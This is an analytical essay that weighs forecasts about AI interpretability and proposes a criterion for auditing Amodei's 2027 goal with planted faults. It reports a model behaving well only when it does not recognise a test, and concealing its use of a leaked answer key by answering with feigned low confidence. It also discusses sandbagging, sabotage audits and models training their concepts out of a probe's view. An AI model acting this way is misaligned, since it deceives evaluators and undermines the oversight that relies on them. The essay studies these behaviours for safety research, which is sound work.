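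The 44 claims amount to far fewer than 44 independent tests, because six come from Brooks, four come from a single paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and the car companies were reacting to one another. Sorting so few cases by date, tone and employer is likely to turn up a pattern somewhere, even if the verdicts were random.

Hindsight also shaped the choice of claims, since people still quote Musk partly because he was wrong. The surveys avoid this problem because their organisers decided beforehand what to ask and whom to ask. That is a good reason to give the surveys, despite their faults, more weight than the quotations.

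Many graders had a stake in the result. Brooks grades his own predictions, and Steinhardt ranked himself near the top of his own list. Todd, who argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, concludes that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred. AI Impacts, which helped run the 2016 survey, published Levermore's favourable grading of it. All of them explained their scores, so readers can disagree with particular judgements, but the graders may still have decided close calls in their own favour.

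*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular contests on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, to find out which kinds of forecaster to trust about the longer term. These contests would be better evidence than old interviews. But in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions about 2024 and their views on risks up to 2100, so the short-term results did not help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists.

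## Current forecasts about understanding frontier models

The remarks from 2016 and 2017 about whether anyone would understand neural networks included no timeframe. Since 2023, researchers and executives have made several predictions that include a year or at least something that can be checked later.

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons. Brooks published a prediction about language models in March 2025. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for 2027 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Two sceptical responses followed in May. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda doubted that the methods would become dependable enough for the most powerful systems. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan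 Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued for putting less effort into them. The boldest forecast comes second-hand, from the host of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*.

| Who | Wording | Kind | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Users can "know the true reasons" for a system's choice | Forecast: "unlikely" (10–40%) | 2028 |
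| Amodei | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | Goal | 2027 |
| Amodei | "a true 'MRI for AI'" | Forecast: "would bet strongly" | 2030–2035 |
| Nanda | No "high reliability methods" for superintelligent systems "via current research paradigms" | Forecast | None |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | "we should assume it will not work out" | Advice | None |
| Brooks | Models that explain "which data led to what outputs will be key" | Forecast | 2026–2035 |
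| Ho, according to the host | "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028" | Forecast | 2028 |

Amodei forecast that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means 2030 at the earliest if it takes the full five years. He also set a separate goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. If the goal and the forecast describe roughly the same ability, he probably didn't expect to meet the goal.

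### The case for a scan

Amodei wants a test for AI models that is likely to find a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, fix any faults they found and scan it again. His main evidence in 2025 that this could work was an exercise in which several teams found a flaw that had been planted in a model, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

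The evidence is better now. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability methods, describes how Anthropic used them, including linear probes, to assess its model Claude Mythos Preview. To make a linear probe, researchers average a model's activations over many texts about a concept to get a direction, then measure how closely new activations point the same way. A probe for "this is a test" suggested that the model recognised between 8% and 17% of its safety tests as tests. When the researchers suppressed this idea in the model, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, so the ordinary tests had made the model look a little safer than it was.

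Another method trains a second AI model to describe activations in plain English. During one task, Mythos came across the answer key. The second model's description of Mythos's activations included the idea that too much confidence would look suspicious. Mythos then gave the correct answer with low confidence, which would have seemed normal to someone who read only the answer.

These are good examples of what a scan could do, but the second model is as opaque as the first and tends to guess when it lacks the information. Finding a relevant part also doesn't show how to repair it. Anthropic's researchers suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code, hoping to make Mythos less aggressive, but it became more aggressive. The model had apparently been relying on those features to avoid risky actions.

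Nobody can tell from such examples how many problems the tools miss. In its May 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aimed to include interpretability findings in its safety assessments by 1 October, and to check its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company had described its roadmap goals as "ambitious but achievable". In an October update, Anthropic said that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability findings. But it had tested its safety arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it intended, and it retired the goal in its current form.

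Retiring that goal didn't cancel the one for 2027, which Amodei had set separately. But tests on misaligned models are what would show whether the 2027 goal has been met. The 2027 goal is *undecided*, and with under four weeks of 2026 left, Anthropic seems closer to using the tools routinely than to demonstrating success.

### How reliable is reliable?

Nanda tentatively suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Amodei's "most" could mean anything above half. A scan that caught 80% of hidden problems would meet Amodei's goal without contradicting Nanda's prediction, so they disagree less than their essay titles suggest.

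Nanda used to accept the usual argument for studying a model's internals, which is that a deceptive AI would find it much harder to fake its internal activity than to say the right things. He now thinks that methods based on internals have faults as serious as those of methods based on outputs. Researchers can show that a mechanism for deception exists by finding it, but if they find none, they may have missed it.

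In the discussion of Nanda's post on LessWrong, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. The explanation of the network that adds numbers on a circle is more complete, but that network is not a frontier model. A further reply was that 99.9% of a model might consist of a great many small rules that each make sense but whose combined effect nobody could predict.

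Nanda's forecast has conditions that its title leaves out. It concerns superintelligent systems, assumes no major change in research methods, and makes an exception for "mech interp geniuses in a data center", meaning large numbers of AI systems doing the research. As worded, the forecast is *undecided* and will remain so until superintelligent systems exist.

Readers would probably have taken the title to be about AI in the next few years. That claim is *undecided* too, though the evidence slightly favors him. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that its audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but a model that hides its aims should be harder to catch. A British government test a month earlier found no reliable way to detect models that deliberately underperform, although the more promising methods needed deep access to the model.

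Nanda has acted on his doubts. In December 2025 he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed for complete understanding and preferred work it could test on current models. According to a summary by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". But Nanda told Wiblin's podcast, 80,000 Hours, that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. He still wants people to invest in interpretability because, although he doesn't think it can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, he doesn't think any other method can either.

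### The case against working upwards from the parts

In an AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. They say researchers shouldn't expect to explain an AI neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking each molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could describe the model, they say, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model instead. A summary also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

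They support this with a list of disappointments. In 2021 researchers found a clear theme in the sentences that most activated one unit of the language model BERT, but the theme disappeared when they used another collection of text. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts that a model with 70 billion weights used for one task. Those parts explained the model's behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

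The argument about length is an objection to complete explanations, but a scan requires much less. A doctor can test for diabetes without describing the whole body, and a probe can likewise check a terabyte of weights for one kind of fault. The argument about unusual cases is stronger, because a scan that detects typical deception may miss unusual forms.

They recommend starting from patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. Practice has moved somewhat in this direction. Probes work this way, and Nanda said that simple adjustments to activations had been more effective than complex methods when Anthropic studied whether Claude Sonnet knew it was being tested. This report gives no verdict on their advice, but their claim that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" was harsh in 2025, and the Mythos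 assessment and the recent work on single neurons make it harder to defend.

### Explanations in 2028 and beyond

The 2023 survey asked about the "true reasons" for an AI system's decisions. It defined these as a correct account of the system's internal decision-making that people can understand, so a merely plausible explanation would not count. Of the 912 researchers who answered, only 20% thought it more likely than not that people would have such an account for typical leading systems in 2028. On a similar question about 2043, the median answer was an even chance, so they expected slow progress. On the prediction-market website Manifold, which has a poll with the same question, one reader objected that nobody should rely on an AI's account of its reasons without a way to verify it.

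The best evidence for the optimistic minority is a 2026 method called the Jacobian lens. For a word such as "France", it finds the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the chance that the model will say that word. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers used it while asking Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The direction for "France" became active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "China", the answer changed to match. When they inserted a concept and asked Claude what it was thinking about, Claude named it.

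This does test faithfulness, and it suggests that some of what a model reports about itself depends on what is happening inside it. But the researchers who ran the test had access to the activations, whereas the survey asked about users. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning also shows how easily training can make a model's explanations less complete. The forecast is *undecided*, and the majority view still looks right.

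Ho spoke more cautiously than his host. Asked whether people could deeply understand a language model, Ho, whose company sells interpretability, called it "very, very possible" and admitted that he was biased. He also thought sparse autoencoders had mostly solved superposition, but by late 2026 his own researchers were reading neurons directly and questioning whether superposition was so common. "Fully decode" has no agreed meaning. If it means passing the tests that the addition network passed, 2028 looks very optimistic.

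Whether Brooks's prediction holds depends on what "which data" means. In his first review, in January 2026, he counted the links Google's Gemini gives to its sources as progress. These links identify pages users can check, but not the training examples that shaped the model's answer. Ho hopes researchers will one day know how every piece of training data affects a model, which would satisfy a much stronger reading of the prediction.

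Brooks's prediction is better supported on its weaker reading. He expected builders to surround language models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", and he cites coding assistants, which became far more useful once companies specialised them. The prediction runs to the end of 2035, so it is *undecided*. It may be hard to settle even then, because he didn't say how to measure whether explanations were "key" to good products or merely useful.

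### What people can bet on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, opened a Manifold market, closing at the end of 2026, on whether anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Explaining how models talk like people would count, but finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France would not, because older programs could store such facts. The market's probability fell from 26%, when 789 people had traded, to 11%, when 802 had.

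Yudkowsky decides the result by his own judgment, and he sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. A "no" would not resolve Lipson's old worry about unfamiliar concepts, because the models might contain no such concepts or might contain many that nobody has recognised.

Other markets have looser criteria. In *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, the model counts as solved when researchers generally accept that most of its computations are "sufficiently understood". The market displayed 33% as a chance, even though the question is about the percentage solved.

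Manifold also has a market on how much revenue the most successful seller of mechanistic interpretability will earn in 2028. Traders thought $10 million to $100 million was the most likely range. Sales don't measure understanding, since customers may pay for explanations that are plausible but wrong. But the market's description includes a much better test, which is whether someone can erase large parts of a model and rewrite them without making it perform worse.

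### The 2027 goal as a question

Amodei's goal needs a resolution criterion before anyone can score it fairly. Here is one possible version:

> By 31 December 2027, will auditors with access to a frontier model's internals reliably identify at least 11 of 20 kinds of planted problem, raise false alarms on at most 5% of clean copies, and reliably identify at least four more kinds than auditors without that access?

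An outside group would prepare 400 copies of the model. It would plant each of the 20 kinds of problem in ten copies and give the other 200 harmless extra training, so that auditors couldn't spot the faulty copies by noticing that they had been changed. The auditors could give one diagnosis per copy. Identifying a kind "reliably" would mean naming it correctly in at least nine of its ten copies.

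The deadline is generous, because "by 2027" could also mean before 2027 begins. Without an exact date, a company could choose whichever reading suited it.

*Most* and *reliably* need separate numbers. Suppose a tool catches 60% of the copies with each kind of problem. It catches most of the faulty copies, so a company could announce success, but it detects no kind reliably. Its chance of catching at least nine copies out of ten is

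10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

It would therefore pass on about one kind in 20. A tool that caught 95% would pass on about 18.

The limit on *false alarms* stops auditors from succeeding by calling every copy faulty. Even a 5% rate would be a nuisance in practice, because serious faults may be rare. If 10 of 1,000 models had one, a scan that caught 90% of them would raise nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. A developer that releases a few models a year would have time to investigate every alarm, but a service that scanned thousands would not.

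The comparison needs two teams with the same time, computing power and AI assistance. The first would see only what the model writes, and the second could also examine its weights and activations. Without the first team, a company could credit interpretability with finding problems that anyone would have found by talking to the model. If the first team identified 18 kinds of problem, the second could not beat it by four, and the answer would be no. That seems right, because examining the weights and activations would then have added little.

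The outside group must also choose the faults and keep them secret, or a developer could pick ones that its tool is known to find. Some of the models should have learned to hide their faults, and some faults should come from badly designed training rewards, as they might in real life. Even so, a tool that finds planted faults might miss natural ones, and nobody has a complete list of those.

Finally, the *model* must have been its developer's most capable public model at some point in 2027, since a good result would be easier to get on an old, small one. The organisers would announce the audit beforehand and publish the result whether or not the goal was met. If nobody runs an audit, the goal counts as untested rather than met.

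### Adjusting a forecast of 70%

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an expert gives this question a 70% chance of a "yes". The record of earlier claims ought to affect how far we believe that number. A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to serve as a guide. One simple method takes the success rate in the class and averages it with the expert's figure:

adjusted forecast = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × success rate

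A few cases can't justify a rate of 0% or 100%, so the usual estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With one success in 11 cases, the estimated rate is 2/13, or 15%. The table counts claims that came partly true as failures.

| Reference class | Successes | Rate used | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors of altered pictures tested in 2017 | 0 of 10 | 8% | 39% |
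| Dated arrivals of self-driving, as understood | 1 of 11 | 15% | 43% |
| Dated arrivals of self-driving, as worded | 3 of 11 | 31% | 50% |
| Dated forecast about explaining game moves, as worded | 1 of 1 | 67% | 68% |

Adjusting the forecast for the results of the 2016 survey would leave it at 70%, because the milestones arrived about as often as the researchers had predicted. Adjusting for the 2022 survey would raise it, because nine milestones came early and none late, but that survey was graded so soon that hardly any could have been late.

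The answer ranges from 39% to 70% or more, depending mostly on which class of forecasts is used. It also depends on the choice of equal weights. If the old record had a weight of only one fifth, the second row would give 59% instead of 43%. The class closest in subject, forecasts about explanation that specify a date, contains only one forecast, and its outcome is undecided if the explanation must be faithful.

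One could also adjust the date using Todd's estimate that the progress AI company leaders had expected in six months took six to 18 months. If a goal set in April 2025 for the end of 2027 took up to three times as long as planned, it could be met as late as spring 2033, which is within the range of Amodei's own forecast.

### Does the old record transfer?

Self-driving cars are in some ways a poor comparison for interpretability. A car company has to wait for rare situations on real roads, but an interpretability researcher can run the same model on a million inputs overnight. Nobody has to approve the experiment, and a mistake doesn't injure anyone. But one of the LessWrong readers with experience in neuroscience thought the deepest problems of neuroscience would remain even if experiments were easy.

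The comparison works better for reliability. Several teams finding one planted flaw is a bit like a car driving a chosen route in good conditions. Both show that a method can work, but not how well it will work in rare cases.

Adversarial examples are probably the best guide, because defences against them failed when attackers adapted. Training can have a similar effect on probes. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects some concept, but the concept still helps the model earn rewards, training may move the concept to a direction the probe doesn't detect. Astral Codex Ten says this is easy for a model to do. Developers should therefore keep probes out of training, and auditors should test the probes on models that have had a chance to evade them.

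The main reason to expect faster progress than in 2013 to 2017 is that AI now does part of the research. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that the company's earlier forecast would be clearly wrong by mid-2027, but said AI might by then make research engineering about twice as fast.

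Recent forecasts of AI's abilities also have a better record than the old ones about cars, though a mixed one. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Julian Schrittwieser's forecast that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the figure would have been about 11 hours at the end of June, so Schrittwieser was right if a 50% success rate is enough. The same list quotes David Patterson as seeing "zero chance" that AI would be unable to do all jobs by the end of 2026, which is almost certainly wrong.

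Faster research helps less if the models change faster too. Suppose a thorough study of one model takes 18 months and a new model comes out every six. By the time the researchers finish, three newer models are out. If AI makes the researchers three times as fast, the study takes six months and only one newer model is out when they finish. But if AI also helps developers release a model every two months, there are three again. Amodei had this race in mind when he called for limits on exports of AI chips to China. He thought the limits might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability.

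Some of Nanda's readers also expect future models to reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in words. Auditors would lose the written reasoning and need interpretability more than ever, but tools built for today's models might not work. It therefore matters how well methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. The return to single neurons is encouraging because reading neurons doesn't require training a new sparse autoencoder for every model.

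For the rewritten question, the record of adversarial defences deserves more weight than the record of car companies, and a well-run audit deserves more weight than either. A hypothetical forecast of 70% for the end of 2027 should come down, probably to below 50%, because Amodei's range starts in 2030 and Anthropic's tests on misaligned models have fallen short of its plans. The lower forecast could still be too low if AI systems do most of the research.
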